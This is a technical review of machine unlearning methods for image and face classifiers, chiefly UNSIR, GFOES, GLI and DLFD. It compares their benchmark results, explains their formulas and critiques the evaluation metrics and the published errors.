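The low-confidence vectors lie near the borders between classes. They don't have to look like the forgotten class, but they help if their average points in roughly the same direction as the average features of its real images. For one step of training, Dehghani and colleagues prove that the synthetic vectors raise the forgotten class's expected score relative to a retained class j if

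μ_synthetic · μ_real > |r_j|

where the two μ are those averages and r_j is an approximation error. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a collection of small photos in 200 classes, they could recover classes from several recent unlearning methods. For some methods, recovery worked better than on the retrained model, which is much stronger evidence of a leftover trace than recovery alone.

A method that mainly changes the final layer looks vulnerable to this kind of test. For UNSIR, though, the independent evidence that traces of the forgotten class remain comes from membership attacks and from the model's features and weights. When Tarun and colleagues tested relearning on ResNet18 with one class removed, they found no sign of easy recovery.

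The membership attacks by Foster and colleagues found traces of the forgotten class after UNSIR, especially in the Vision Transformer. After that model unlearned rockets, the attack still identified 29.13% of the rocket photos as training data, about nine times the share for the retrained model. On ResNet18, the attack identified almost none of them, although the model still labelled more than a quarter of the rockets correctly. A low attack score is therefore poor evidence that UNSIR has removed a class.

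### Removing part of a class or random images

Foster and colleagues also removed one kind of object from a broad CIFAR-20 group, such as rockets from a group of vehicles. The other vehicles stay in the training data, so the retrained model can still label a rocket correctly if the rocket resembles them. The paper describes no change to UNSIR for this task. UNSIR's original noise depends only on the label, which rockets share with the rest of the group, so it cannot target rockets alone.

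| Network and images removed | Forget accuracy: original | Retrained | UNSIR | Attack: retrained | UNSIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, rockets | 79.34% | 10.74% | 59.20% | 3.85% | 33.53% |
| ResNet18, lamps | 72.66% | 22.95% | 50.44% | 4.29% | 38.64% |
| ResNet18, babies | 86.98% | 80.03% | 82.73% | 44.82% | 75.76% |
| ResNet18, sea | 96.27% | 91.47% | 95.49% | 52.09% | 80.44% |
| Vision Transformer, rockets | 94.53% | 22.26% | 74.93% | 3.44% | 27.27% |
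| Vision Transformer, sea | 99.22% | 95.12% | 94.25% | 65.96% | 76.96% |

UNSIR's accuracy on babies and sea was close to the retrained model's, but so was the original model's, because the network can learn nearly everything it needs from other images in those groups. Where retraining changed accuracy a lot, UNSIR produced only part of that change, less than a third for rockets and about 45% for lamps. In all six cases, the attack also identified more of the removed images after UNSIR than after retraining. Accuracy on the retained images was again within two points of the retrained model's.

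Both Foster and colleagues and Li and colleagues left UNSIR out of their tests of forgetting random examples because it was designed for forgetting classes. Spartalis and colleagues included it by generating the noise from the forgotten images to maximise the model's error on them, which breaks the zero-glance condition.

In one later test, the forget set was a random 10% of the training data, and the gap from the retrained model was the average of four differences: accuracy on the forget, retain and test sets, and accuracy of a membership attack. On ResNet18, the gap for UNSIR was 10.75 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 36.25 on CIFAR-100 and 23.75 on TinyImageNet. Plain fine-tuning on the retained data had gaps of 13.75, 36.00 and 22.00 points, so the noise made little difference by this measure. A finer comparison, using all the probabilities that the models give to the forgotten images,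 put UNSIR closer than fine-tuning to the retrained model on both CIFAR datasets, and at less than half the distance on CIFAR-100.

The gaps were much smaller on a Vision Transformer, between 1 and 2.5 points on the same three datasets. On TinyImageNet, for example, the retrained transformer still labelled 90% of the removed images correctly, and the one treated with UNSIR labelled 92%. This is weak evidence for UNSIR, because fine-tuning did about as well.

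UNSIR did worse in a larger test on a Vision Transformer trained on about 1.2 million ImageNet photos. The model had to forget 5,000 of them, with only 45,000 retained photos available. The membership attack's accuracy rose from 71% before unlearning to 77% afterwards. Accuracy on the retained photos also rose, from 94% to 99%, so the repair step may have overfitted the model to that small sample. The test had no retrained model for comparison, but the attack's higher accuracy is hard to interpret as forgetting.

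### GKT: unlearning without real data

EMMN, the zero-shot extension of UNSIR, replaces the real images in the repair step with a second kind of noise. Gated knowledge transfer (GKT), which the four researchers who developed UNSIR published in 2023, also uses no real data but trains a new network.

GKT is a form of distillation in which a student network learns to copy the original model, called the teacher, using only artificial images. To keep the student from learning the forgotten class, a gate blocks images to which the teacher gives that class more than a small probability. For example, if the class is "cat" and the threshold is 1%, the student never trains on an image that the teacher scores as 30% cat, but it does copy the teacher's output for one scored as 0.1% cat and 80% dog.

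This removes the need for retained data, but the student can learn only what the artificial images convey. In the tests by Song and colleagues, GKT forgot the removed classes completely and kept 87.41% accuracy on the rest of Fashion-MNIST with one class removed. On CIFAR-10 it kept only 55.23%, compared with 90.23% for the original model. In *MUBox* the student failed altogether, with 11.08% accuracy on the nine retained CIFAR-10 classes. It would score about the same by giving the same answer every time, so its 0% accuracy on the forgotten class is not evidence of selective forgetting.

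The two groups also report different speeds. Li and colleagues found that GKT took about a fifth as long as retraining, while Song and colleagues found that it took longer, 14,761 seconds against 10,816 for retraining.

### GFOES: forgetting with very little retained data

GFOES keeps the zero-glance condition and still uses some retained images, but it generates the noise differently. UNSIR optimizes the noise to have a high loss for the forgotten class and relies on the repair step to fix any damage to other classes. GFOES is designed to predict and avoid that damage.

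It trains a generator, a network that turns random numbers into synthetic images labelled as the forgotten class. The original model's loss on these images is L_max, which should be high. A copy of the model then trains for one epoch on the synthetic images and the few retained ones, as a rehearsal of the actual unlearning. The copy's loss on the retained images is L_min, which should be low. The generator learns to minimise

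λ / L_max + (1 − λ) L_min

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between forgetting and retention.

Because 1/L can't fall below zero, dividing by L_max prevents the runaway growth that UNSIR needs a penalty on pixel values to control. The gradient of 1/L is −∇L/L², so at a loss of 4 it pushes the loss up only a sixteenth as strongly as UNSIR's gradient would.

GFOES also adjusts λ during training by adding a small multiple of 1/L_max − L_min. If L_max is 4 and L_min is 0.5, the difference is −0.25, so λ falls and the retained classes get more weight. Once the generator is ready, unlearning takes two epochs, much like impair and repair. The first epoch uses synthetic and retained images at a learning rate of 0.004, and the second uses only retained images at 0.0004.

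Song and colleagues report these accuracies on the retained classes, for different shares of the retained data:

| Method | CIFAR-10, 1 class removed: 5% | 10% | 20% | CIFAR-100, 10 classes removed: 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained on the sample | 47.21% | 58.43% | 69.38% | 47.23% | 50.95% | 54.24% |
| GKT | 55.23% | 55.23% | 55.23% | 30.29% | 30.29% | 30.29% |
| UNSIR | 84.00% | 84.19% | 86.94% | 63.53% | 65.31% | 67.78% |
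| GFOES | 86.35% | 87.93% | 88.97% | 67.00% | 68.06% | 69.47% |

The retrained model here was trained only on the small sample, so its low accuracy reflects how little a new network can learn from 250 images per class. Unlike the usual retrained reference, it doesn't indicate how much accuracy a model should lose by forgetting a class.

UNSIR depends on retained data, but less than the original tests suggested. With 500 images per CIFAR-10 class, its accuracy fell by about 6 points here and 13 in the test by Tarun and colleagues, where it collapsed only at 50 images per class. GFOES is two to four points better than UNSIR in the table, but much slower. For one CIFAR-10 class, GFOES took 620 seconds, nearly all of it to train the generator, while UNSIR took 27.

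Song and colleagues also tested GFOES with the same two phases but no synthetic images, an experiment that was missing for UNSIR. Fine-tuning on 10% of the retained CIFAR-10 data alone reduced accuracy on the forgotten class from 85.82% to 11.30%. Adding the synthetic images reduced it to zero and left accuracy on the retained classes at 87.54%, compared with 77.16% without them. Most of the forgetting in GFOES therefore comes from training at a high learning rate on data that lacks the class.

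## GLI: forgetting individual images by perturbing retained ones

UNSIR and its successors work from a class label, so they can't make a model forget some images in a class and keep the rest. Choi and colleagues designed Guided Loss-Increasing (GLI) to forget individual images from face classifiers that predict age group, sex or expression, where deleting someone's photos leaves every class in place. GLI alters retained photos so that the network's features for them differ more from those of the photos to be forgotten, then trains the model on the altered photos with their correct labels.

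For comparison, Choi and colleagues built a version of UNSIR for individual images. It starts from random noise and optimises it until its features are far from those of a forgotten image. They suspected that such noise damages features the model needs for its task. GLI therefore starts from a real photo and adds a loss term to keep that photo in its own class.

### The objective

For a retained image x with label y and a forgotten image x′, GLI looks for a perturbation η, a change to each pixel, that solves

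arg max over η of d(F(x + η), F(x′)) − ℓ(x + η, y)

F gives the network's logits for an image, the numbers that the softmax function turns into probabilities. The function d measures the distance between two images' logits, and ℓ is the cross-entropy loss. The distance term favours perturbations that move the retained image's logits away from those of the forgotten image. The loss term, which Choi and colleagues call class-loss guidance, penalises perturbations that make the model less sure of the retained image's true class.

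The distance is the L2 norm, the ordinary straight-line distance:

d(a, b) = √Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)²

Choi and colleagues also tried the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute differences, and cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of the two lists. They chose L2 because it gave the best overall results. Their theoretical case for L2 is weaker, because in their supplement they describe L1 as more sensitive to outliers than L2, when the reverse is true. For example, if two lists differ by 1, 1 and 4, the largest difference makes up 67% of the L1 distance but 89% of the sum of squares used to calculate the L2 distance.

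### The algorithm

GLI repeats the following procedure for each batch of training images:

1. Draw retained images with their labels, and draw forgotten images to pair with them.
2. Draw the starting noise η from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.01, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.
3. Add η to the retained image and clip the result so that every pixel stays between 0 and 1.
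4. Compute the perturbation loss, L = w · ℓ(x + η, y) − (1 − w) · d(F(x + η), F(x′)), where w sets the weight of the guidance.
5. Move each pixel of the noise by a fixed amount α in the direction that lowers this loss: η ← η − α · sign(∇L).
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the noise has had T updates.
7. Train the model on the final perturbed image with its true label, using ordinary gradient descent.

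Line 21 of the published algorithm, in step 4, has a misprint. It defines the total loss, L_perturb, as w · L_class + (1 − w) · L_perturb, so the total appears in its own definition. The L_perturb on the right-hand side should be L_forget, the negative distance, which is calculated in line 17 but not used in any later line.

The sign function in step 5 discards the size of the gradient. If the gradient for three pixels is (0.5, −0.002, 0.03) and α is 0.01, the noise changes by (−0.01, +0.01, −0.01), so the pixel with the weakest gradient moves as far as the one with the strongest. Because only the sign is used, the weight w matters only for pixels where the gradients of the distance term and the class loss have opposite signs. Researchers use the same kind of step to make adversarial examples, images with small changes that cause a network to mislabel them.

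Choi and colleagues give no values for T or α. When Peng and colleagues later ran GLI to compare it with their own method, they tuned the number of perturbation steps between 2 and 5.

In the algorithm, F is part of the original model, which stays fixed while the new model trains. The perturbed images therefore don't adapt to what the new model has already forgotten, and a company could in principle prepare them all in advance. GLI uses the forgotten photo only to help determine the direction in which the retained photo's pixels move. It doesn't blend the two photos as mixup does, although the supplement calls the perturbed images "mixed images".

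### The warm-up

The weight of the guidance, w, grows during the procedure. Choi and colleagues introduced this warm-up to keep the forgetting loss from escalating. The formula is linear:

wᵢ = w_init + i · (w_final − w_init) / (N − 1)

For example, if w rises from 0.2 to 0.8 over 101 batches, it is 0.2 for batch 0, 0.5 for batch 50 and 0.8 for batch 100. The weight of the distance term, 1 − w, falls at the same time, so the ratio between the guidance and the distance term goes from 1:4 to 4:1. (These values are invented, because the paper doesn't report the real ones.)

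The paper describes the warm-up in two incompatible ways. In the text accompanying the formula, i is the number of the current batch and N the total number of batches. In the algorithm, i counts the perturbation steps within a batch, so the weight restarts from its lowest value with each new batch.

What the model trains on depends on whether the weight rises by batch or by perturbation step. If it rises by batch, the early images move away from the forgotten ones with little to keep them near their own class, and the later images stay closer to theirs. Training would then somewhat resemble UNSIR's impair and repair steps. If the weight rises by perturbation step, each image first moves away from the forgotten ones and then partly returns towards its class, and the model gets the same mixture throughout training.

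The supplement doesn't mention the warm-up, so the published description doesn't show which version produced the results. The batch version seems more likely. It fits the formula, since N is also the number of training iterations in the algorithm, and using the letter i for both counters could easily have caused the mix-up. Two of the same researchers, Choi and Na (2025), later developed a successor to GLI called DLFD in *Distribution-Level Feature Distancing for Machine Unlearning*. Its algorithm sets the weight of the class loss by batch number, which is some indirect evidence for the batch version.

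### A worked example with two features

Suppose the animal shelter's classifier only tells cats from dogs, and reduces each photo to two numbers. The first is a task feature, which is positive for cats and negative for dogs, with the class boundary at 0. The second is an identity feature, such as coat colour, which varies from cat to cat but is unrelated to species.

The retained photo shows a cat at (1, 0.3), and the forgotten photo shows another cat at (1.5, 0.5). They are 0.54 apart. Without guidance, the retained photo moves directly away from the forgotten one. A push of length 3 takes it to

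(1, 0.3) + 3 × (−0.5, −0.2) / 0.54 ≈ (−1.8, −0.8)

This is well inside the dog region, but the photo still has the label "cat". With guidance, the photo can move the same distance along the identity axis instead, to (1, −2.7). It is then 3.2 from the forgotten photo, compared with 3.5 for the unguided version, and its task feature hasn't changed.

Suppose the model's score s for "cat" is twice the task feature, and the probability of "cat" is 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). The cross-entropy loss is then 3.6 at the unguided position and 0.13 at the guided one, so the objective, distance minus loss, is about −0.1 without guidance and 3.1 with it. The objective is 0.4 at the photo's original position, so by this measure the unguided push is worse than not moving the photo.

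The model then trains for one step on each version, labelled "cat", at a learning rate of 1. Each step adds (1 − p) times the two features to the model's weights, where p is the probability the model assigns to "cat". The weights start at (2, 0).

| Photo used for training | New weights | Confidence on a typical cat (1, 0) or dog (−1, 0) | Confidence on the forgotten cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | (2, 0) | 88.1% | 95.3% |
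| Retained photo, unaltered | (2.12, 0.04) | 89.3% | 96.1% |
| Retained photo, unguided push | (0.26, −0.79) | 56.5% | 50.0% |
| Retained photo, guided push | (2.12, −0.32) | 89.3% | 95.3% |

The unguided photo lowers the model's confidence in the forgotten cat only by nearly destroying its ability to tell cats from dogs. The guided photo preserves that ability but leaves the model's confidence in the forgotten cat unchanged to one decimal place.

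In this model, a training step on one photo changes the score of another in proportion to the inner product of their features. For the unaltered retained photo and the forgotten photo, the product is 1 × 1.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 1.65, so training on the retained photo makes the model more confident about the forgotten one. The guided push reduces the product to 0.15, which removes most of this effect. A longer push of 4 units would make the product negative, and training would then slightly lower the model's confidence about the forgotten photo.

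If the model still confidently classifies the forgotten photo as a cat, unlearning hasn't necessarily failed, since a model retrained without the photo would probably do the same. But the example suggests that it is much easier to explain how GLI preserves performance on the task than how it forgets the photo.

The danger of an unguided push also depends on the pair. If the forgotten photo showed a dog, a push away from it would move the retained cat deeper into the cat class's region, so the distance term and the guidance would push in the same direction. Even with two cats, the retained one moves towards the boundary only if it starts closer to the boundary than the forgotten one. GLI's algorithm doesn't require paired photos to share a class, and with eight equally common age groups, only about one random pair in eight would.

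### Where the example is too simple

The example gives the model a separate axis for identity, but real face classifiers may not have one. Choi and Na point out that hair length and facial structure help both to identify a person and to predict the person's sex. Perturbing the identity information in such a feature also changes the task information. This weakens the useful correlation between features and labels, which Choi and Na call "correlation collapse". They acknowledge that heavily overlapping features remain difficult even for DLFD.

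As evidence of such damage, they plot the features of an age classifier before and after gradient ascent on the forget set. The age groups form clearly separate clusters in the original model and mix together afterwards. This shows that the features for the task got worse, but not that their overlap with identity was the cause, because gradient ascent can also damage a network in other ways.

Choi and colleagues call F a feature extractor, but they also describe its output as logits, the raw scores for each class, and their algorithm calculates the cross-entropy loss directly from it. That works only if F produces one score per class. For an age classifier with eight groups, GLI would then measure distance using just eight numbers, all of them scores for age.

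In such a space, a perturbation can satisfy the objective without changing features of identity. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so adding the same amount c to all K scores moves the image by |c|√K but leaves every probability unchanged. For example, adding 1 to each of eight scores moves the image by about 2.8 without changing the class loss. With two classes, this is the only direction in which an image can move without changing its class probabilities, and it corresponds to coat colour in the example. A perturbation could still change features of identity in the earlier layers, but the objective doesn't require it to.

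### What the method needs

Unlike UNSIR, GLI violates the zero-glance condition because it needs the images being forgotten. A company would therefore have to keep the withdrawn photos until it had finished unlearning. GLI also needs the retained images and their labels. It samples labels for the forgotten images too, but never uses those labels.

With five perturbation steps, each batch requires six forward and backward passes through a network, compared with one for plain fine-tuning. Five are for the inner optimisation of the noise and one trains the model. The algorithm also recomputes the forgotten images' features at every perturbation step, although neither the images nor F have changed, so an implementation could save some computation by reusing the features.

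Unlike NegGrad, GLI never includes the forgotten images in the model's own training loss. It updates the weights only to lower the loss on perturbed retained images. The formula sets no upper limit on the distance term, but the term acts on pixels, and the clipping and fixed number of steps limit how far they can move. The perturbed images can still damage the model if they end up in the wrong class, as the unguided cat did.

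Peng and colleagues describe GLI as a way to preserve accuracy by training on noisy retained images, and they argue that it does not adequately prevent catastrophic unlearning. Their description omits that GLI also relies on these images to make the model forget, since it has no separate forgetting step.

### Why the model should forget

Choi and colleagues explain at some length why the guidance should preserve accuracy, but say much less about why the model should forget. They essentially argue that the perturbed images have features far from those of the forgotten images, so a model that trains on the perturbed images will unlearn the forgotten ones.

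This argument is incomplete because moving a retained photo away from a forgotten one leaves the forgotten photo unchanged and gives the model no training signal for it. The loss on the forgotten photo can change only as a side effect. For the model to forget in the relevant sense, its loss must also rise more on forgotten photos than on photos it has never seen. If the loss rose equally on both, the difference that a membership inference attack exploits would remain.

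Several mechanisms could produce the side effect. Training on retained data alone makes a network lose some of what it memorised, as the tests of UNSIR's repair step suggest. This can't be the full explanation, since GLI caused more forgetting than plain fine-tuning in the tests by Choi and colleagues. Perturbing images in any direction may also weaken memorised details, because the network has to classify images whose fine details have changed.

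The mechanism closest to the original argument is that the model learns to disregard features that identify individuals, because they change while the label stays the same. The two-feature example doesn't quite fit this, because its weight for coat colour goes from 0 to −0.32. The model has therefore learned a new, false association between coat colour and being a cat. The associations created by pushing away from many different forgotten cats might cancel out, but they might also add up if the withdrawn photos have something in common.

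Choi and colleagues compared GLI with versions that lack the guidance or keep its weight fixed. Those comparisons test how well the model keeps its accuracy while it forgets, but they can't identify what causes the forgetting. Perturbing the retained photos with random noise of the same size would test whether the direction of the perturbation matters. Another control would push the retained photos away from photos of strangers who were never in the training set. If the model forgot just as much, the withdrawn photos would be contributing nothing to the forgetting.

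Without such controls, the explanation is a plausible hypothesis and may not hold for every task. Peng and colleagues found that models often still recognised much of a class that GLI was supposed to remove.

DLFD also pushes retained images away, but it measures the distance between whole batches instead of pairs. It uses optimal transport, which finds the way to match two sets of features with the smallest total distance. Choi and Na argue that optimising images one at a time can disrupt the relationships between features. They are criticising earlier methods that maximise the model's error and do not name GLI, but GLI also compares images in pairs. DLFD also has a stopping rule, which GLI lacks. It monitors how much the model has forgotten and, past a threshold, switches to ordinary training on unaltered retained images. DLFD leaves the same gap in the argument, because it also trains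 the model only on retained images.

A more direct approach is to alter the forgotten images themselves. *Not All Wrong Is Bad* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, 2025) describes AMUN, which fine-tunes the model on the adversarial examples closest to each forgotten image. This changes the class boundary around that image and leaves most of the model's behaviour unchanged. After AMUN had removed a random 10% of CIFAR-10, even strong membership inference attacks did no better than guessing. It is much clearer why AMUN should affect the forgotten images than why GLI should, because AMUN trains on examples close to them.

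## GLI and UNSIR tested on face images

Choi and colleagues tested GLI on two collections of face photos. Choi and Na had built both collections the year before, for *Towards Machine Unlearning Benchmarks* (2023), because researchers had mostly tested unlearning on whole classes.

### The two benchmarks

MUFAC (Machine Unlearning for Facial Age Classifier) has 13,068 photos of people in South Korea. Each photo has an age label and a number identifying the person, and the model sorts the faces into eight age groups. *Robust Continual Unlearning against Knowledge Erosion and Forgetting Reversal* (2026), which still uses the benchmark, counts 1,216 people with 8 to 24 photos each. MUCAC (Machine Unlearning for Celebrity Attribute Classifier) has 30,000 photos from CelebA, a public collection of celebrity faces. Its model classifies each face as male or female, old or young, and smiling or not,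 and accuracy is the average over the three.

For MUFAC, the original model trains on 10,025 photos, split 85:15 into a retain set of 8,525 and a forget set of 1,500. Another 1,539 photos are used to measure accuracy, and 1,504 "unseen" photos are used for the membership inference attack. Nobody appears in more than one of these sets. If some of a forgotten person's photos had stayed in the retain set, even the retrained model would have trained on that face. Choi and colleagues give the same 85:15 ratio for MUCAC, but *Attack and Reset for Unlearning* (Jung, Cho and colleagues, 2024) lists 15,711 retained and 10,135 forgotten photos, about 61:39.

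The attack is a logistic regression on the model's losses for the forgotten and unseen photos. If its accuracy is M, the forgetting score is |M − 0.5|, and lower is better. For example, the original ResNet18 has a score of 0.2136 on MUFAC, so the attack is right 71.36% of the time.

### A version of UNSIR for individual people

To make UNSIR forget individual people, Choi and colleagues replaced the objective for its noise with

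arg max over x of d(F(x), F(x′))

where x is the noise image, x′ a forgotten photo, F the model's logits and d a distance. The 2023 version also has a penalty that keeps the pixel values small.

The change removes much of the reason to expect UNSIR to work. The original noise forces a large change in the model because it is paired with the label to which the model gives the lowest probability. In the adapted version, the noise only differs from one photo, and the published algorithm doesn't specify its label. The "UNSIR" results on these benchmarks therefore come from an adaptation that Tarun and colleagues neither designed nor tuned.

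Choi and Na reported the impair and repair steps separately in 2023. On MUFAC, the impair step lowered accuracy only from 59.51% to 58.93% and the forgetting score from 0.2136 to 0.2089, whereas in the original UNSIR face test it lowered accuracy on the retained people by about 28 points. On MUCAC, it had a larger effect than on MUFAC, lowering accuracy from 88.52% to 70.87% and the forgetting score from 0.0568 to 0.0324. The repair step then raised accuracy to 92.20%, but the forgetting score rose to 0.0705, which is worse than before unlearning.

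### Results on three networks

The main results are for ResNet18. The supplement by Choi and colleagues adds WideResNet, a ResNet with wider layers, and EfficientNet, a compact network. Each cell gives test accuracy, then the forgetting score.

| Network and benchmark | Original | Retrained | Adapted UNSIR | GLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, MUFAC | 59.52%, 0.2136 | 48.80%, 0.0445 | 59.25%, 0.1990 | 56.85%, 0.0305 |
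| WideResNet, MUFAC | 59.84%, 0.2504 | 58.28%, 0.0817 | 32.42%, 0.0700 | 57.63%, 0.1328 |
| EfficientNet, MUFAC | 57.89%, 0.2784 | 54.25%, 0.0541 | 50.10%, 0.0727 | 57.24%, 0.0654 |
| ResNet18, MUCAC | 90.73%, 0.0319 | 88.71%, 0.0032 | 92.18%, 0.0164 | 91.08%, 0.0032 |
| WideResNet, MUCAC | 89.21%, 0.0361 | 85.90%, 0.0232 | 89.50%, 0.0269 | 89.21%, 0.0084 |
| EfficientNet, MUCAC | 92.51%, 0.0236 | 89.78%, 0.0142 | 92.41%, 0.0316 | 90.96%, 0.0107 |

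On MUFAC with ResNet18, the adapted UNSIR caused little forgetting. The attack's accuracy fell from 71.36% to 69.90%, and plain fine-tuning on the retain set did slightly better, at 69.53%. Jung and colleagues reran the adapted method with ten random seeds and got nearly the same result, with an average accuracy of 58.96% and a forgetting score of 0.2106. GLI reduced the attack's accuracy to 53.05% and test accuracy by 2.7 points.

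The adapted UNSIR gave very different results on the other two networks. WideResNet lost almost half its accuracy, while EfficientNet forgot nearly as much as the retrained model did and lost about eight points of accuracy. UNSIR probably needs different settings for each network, since it did nothing on one and severely reduced accuracy on another. GLI was steadier, but on WideResNet the attack was still right 63.28% of the time, compared with 58.17% for the retrained model.

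MUCAC is a much weaker test because the attack on the original ResNet18 was right only 53.19% of the time. That is about three points above the 50% expected from guessing, and plain fine-tuning removed two of those points.

A control by Jung and colleagues makes GLI's MUFAC result less impressive. They reset a random half of a ResNet18's parameters, then fine-tuned it on the retain set without using the forgotten photos. Over ten runs, this gave an average accuracy of 56.54%, about the same as GLI's, and a lower forgetting score of 0.0153. The comparison is across two papers, and the control trained for ten epochs. Still, it shows that a method can do well on this benchmark without using the forgotten photos, so GLI's low score is little evidence that GLI works because it pushes the model away from them.

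### NegGrad's collapse and the value of guidance

On MUFAC, NegGrad collapsed after about 100 iterations, or a little more than four passes through the forget set at 64 photos per batch. The final model had 40.48% accuracy and a forgetting score of 0.0485. The outcome also depended on the network. EfficientNet ended at 18.90% accuracy, while WideResNet kept 60.10% but forgot little, with a forgetting score of 0.2056.

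Choi and colleagues tested the effect of the guidance by running GLI on ResNet18 without it, with the guidance at a fixed weight, and with the warm-up that gradually raises the weight.

| Version of GLI | MUFAC | MUCAC |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 52.30%, 0.0448 | 85.95%, 0.0017 |
| Fixed guidance | 56.92%, 0.0823 | 91.70%, 0.0144 |
| Guidance with warm-up | 56.85%, 0.0305 | 91.08%, 0.0032 |

Without guidance, GLI lost about 7 points of accuracy on MUFAC, compared with 19 for NegGrad. GLI seems to avoid collapse mostly because it trains on altered retained photos instead of running gradient ascent on forgotten ones. Adding guidance recovers 4.6 points but makes the model forget less.

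The warm-up appears to fix that with almost no downside, but the comparison lacks an important control. Choi and colleagues don't report the fixed weight or the range of the warm-up. If the fixed weight was high, the warm-up applied less guidance on average, and a lower fixed weight might have worked just as well.

Some of the smaller differences in these tests may be noise. The choice of L2 over L1 distance on MUFAC, for instance, is based on accuracies of 56.85% and 56.20%, a difference of ten test photos, and forgetting scores of 0.0305 and 0.0375. With about 3,000 photos, the attack's accuracy has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so the difference in forgetting scores could also be due to chance. Cosine similarity did worse, with a forgetting score of 0.0744.

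### What the Final Score rewards

To rank the methods, Choi and colleagues combine accuracy and forgetting in a Final Score, which the 2023 paper calls NoMUS:

Final Score = (accuracy + 1 − 2 × forgetting score) / 2

For ResNet18 on MUFAC, this gives

GLI: (0.5685 + 1 − 2 × 0.0305) / 2 = 0.7538

Retrained: (0.4880 + 1 − 2 × 0.0445) / 2 = 0.6995

GLI has a higher Final Score than the retrained model it is meant to imitate, which scores 0.6995. An unlearning method that reproduced the retrained model perfectly would therefore rank below GLI, so the Final Score can't measure closeness to retraining. The score is higher when accuracy is high and the attack is weak, regardless of the retrained model's results on either. On MUCAC, even the adapted UNSIR (0.9445) and plain fine-tuning (0.9504) outscore the retrained model (0.9403).

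The WideResNet scores for MUFAC in the supplement are wrong because that row contains the scores for MUCAC. GLI's printed score of 0.9376 is impossible, since its accuracy of 57.63% allows at most 0.788. The correct scores are 0.655 for GLI and 0.710 for the retrained model, so GLI does not outperform the retrained model here.

Comparing GLI directly with the retrained ResNet18 is also difficult because that model looks poorly trained. Removing 15% of the photos lowered its accuracy by 10.7 points, compared with 1.6 points for WideResNet. Jung and colleagues got only 40.32% from retraining on the same data and couldn't get above 55% even with 150 epochs. But when Choi and Na returned to MUFAC in 2025, their retrained ResNet18 reached 60.50%, only 2.8 points below its original model. GLI lost 2.7 points in the earlier test, so it may have been much closer to the accuracy of a properly retrained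 model than the eight-point gap to the 2024 reference suggests.

Zero is probably also the wrong target for the forgetting score on MUFAC. The retrained model has seen neither the forgotten nor the unseen people, yet the attack tells them apart with 54.45% accuracy. This is unlikely to be chance, since the retrained models of Jung and colleagues averaged 55.95% over ten runs. The two groups probably differ in how hard their ages are to guess. If so, GLI's 53.05% suggests that its model differs slightly from the retrained one and doesn't show that GLI forgets better than retraining.

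The score also doesn't show whether the forgotten photos have a lower or higher loss than unseen ones. Choi and Na found that methods that maximise the loss produced abnormally high losses when there were fewer than 100 photos to forget.

### Jensen-Shannon divergence

Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a method shouldn't beat the retrained model at forgetting, and they propose Jensen-Shannon divergence as a more robust measure. It compares the whole distribution of losses on the forgotten photos, Z_f, with the distribution on the unseen photos, Z_u:

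JSD = √[(KL(Z_f ‖ H) + KL(Z_u ‖ H)) / 2]

H is the average of the two distributions, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. JSD is zero if the two distributions are identical.

JSD can detect differences that logistic regression misses. Suppose every forgotten photo has a loss of 1, while half of the unseen photos have a loss of 0 and the other half a loss of 2. The average losses are the same, so the regression finds no useful slope and does no better than guessing. But JSD is at its maximum because the distributions don't overlap.

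| Model, ResNet18 on MUFAC | Forgetting score | JSD |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.2136 | 0.6561 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.1953 | 0.6332 |
| Adapted UNSIR | 0.1990 | 0.6086 |
| GLI | 0.0305 | 0.1103 |
| Retrained | 0.0445 | 0.0633 |
| NegGrad | 0.0485 | 0.0544 |

GLI still has a far better JSD than UNSIR, but it no longer leads. The retrained model and NegGrad both score closer to zero, and NegGrad's score is also closer than GLI's to the retrained model's. Since NegGrad had only 40.48% accuracy, JSD alone isn't enough to judge unlearning either.

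"JSD score" refers to two different measures. The established one, which Spartalis and colleagues use, requires a retrained model. The version for GLI compares two sets of photos within a single model, so a company could compute it without retraining, but it can't show whether the model behaves like a retrained one.

Losses are also a poor measure of what the network's inner layers still contain. *RULER* (2026) tested this with a gender classifier trained on 4,324 photos of 158 people. On its scale, a score of 0.50 is expected when the features hold no trace of individual identities. With 1% of the photos to forget, the original model scored 0.941, and it still scored 0.906 after gradient ascent and 0.868 after fine-tuning. *RULER* did not test GLI. *Memory-Coupled Unlearning for Data-Absent Identity Forgetting* (2026) presents a method that brings an attack on MUFAC close to chance, but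 cautions against treating such a result as proof that all identity information is gone.

### Distribution-Level Feature Distancing

In April 2025, Choi and Na published Distribution-Level Feature Distancing (DLFD), the successor to GLI that compares whole batches of photos instead of pairs. The distance between a retained batch and a forgotten one is the cost of the cheapest way to match them:

D = min over T of Σ Tᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ

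Cᵢⱼ is the cost of matching retained photo i with forgotten photo j, based on the cosine similarity of their features, and Tᵢⱼ is the share of the matching that goes to that pair. Solving this exactly is slow, so DLFD uses the Sinkhorn method, a faster approximation that favours matchings spread over many pairs. (The published formula has the wrong sign on the term for this, which would favour concentrated matchings instead.)

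To see what the matching can add, suppose the features lie on a line, with forgotten photos at 0 and 10 and retained photos at 1 and 9. GLI pairs photos at random, so it may pair 1 with 10 and 9 with 0. Pushing each pair apart by 2 then moves the retained photos to −1 and 11. The total distance within the pairs grows from 18 to 22, but each retained photo is still only 1 away from a forgotten one. DLFD uses the matching with the smallest total distance, which pairs 1 with 0 and 9 with 10. The same push would move the retained photos to 3 and 7, tripling their distance from the nearest forgotten photo.

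DLFD's perturbation step is

x ← x + α · sign(∇ₓ[D − λ · ℓ])

where ℓ is the classification loss and λ its weight. This is close to GLI's step. One difference is that DLFD computes the features with the model in its current state, so its perturbations, unlike GLI's, adapt as the model forgets.

Choi and Na tested DLFD on MUFAC, on MUCAC and on RAF-DB, a collection of faces showing seven emotions. These are the ResNet18 results, again with accuracy first and the forgetting score second:

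| Task | Original | Retrained | UNSIR | DLFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age (MUFAC) | 63.29%, 0.1923 | 60.50%, 0.0767 | 59.50%, 0.0887 | 61.66%, 0.0385 |
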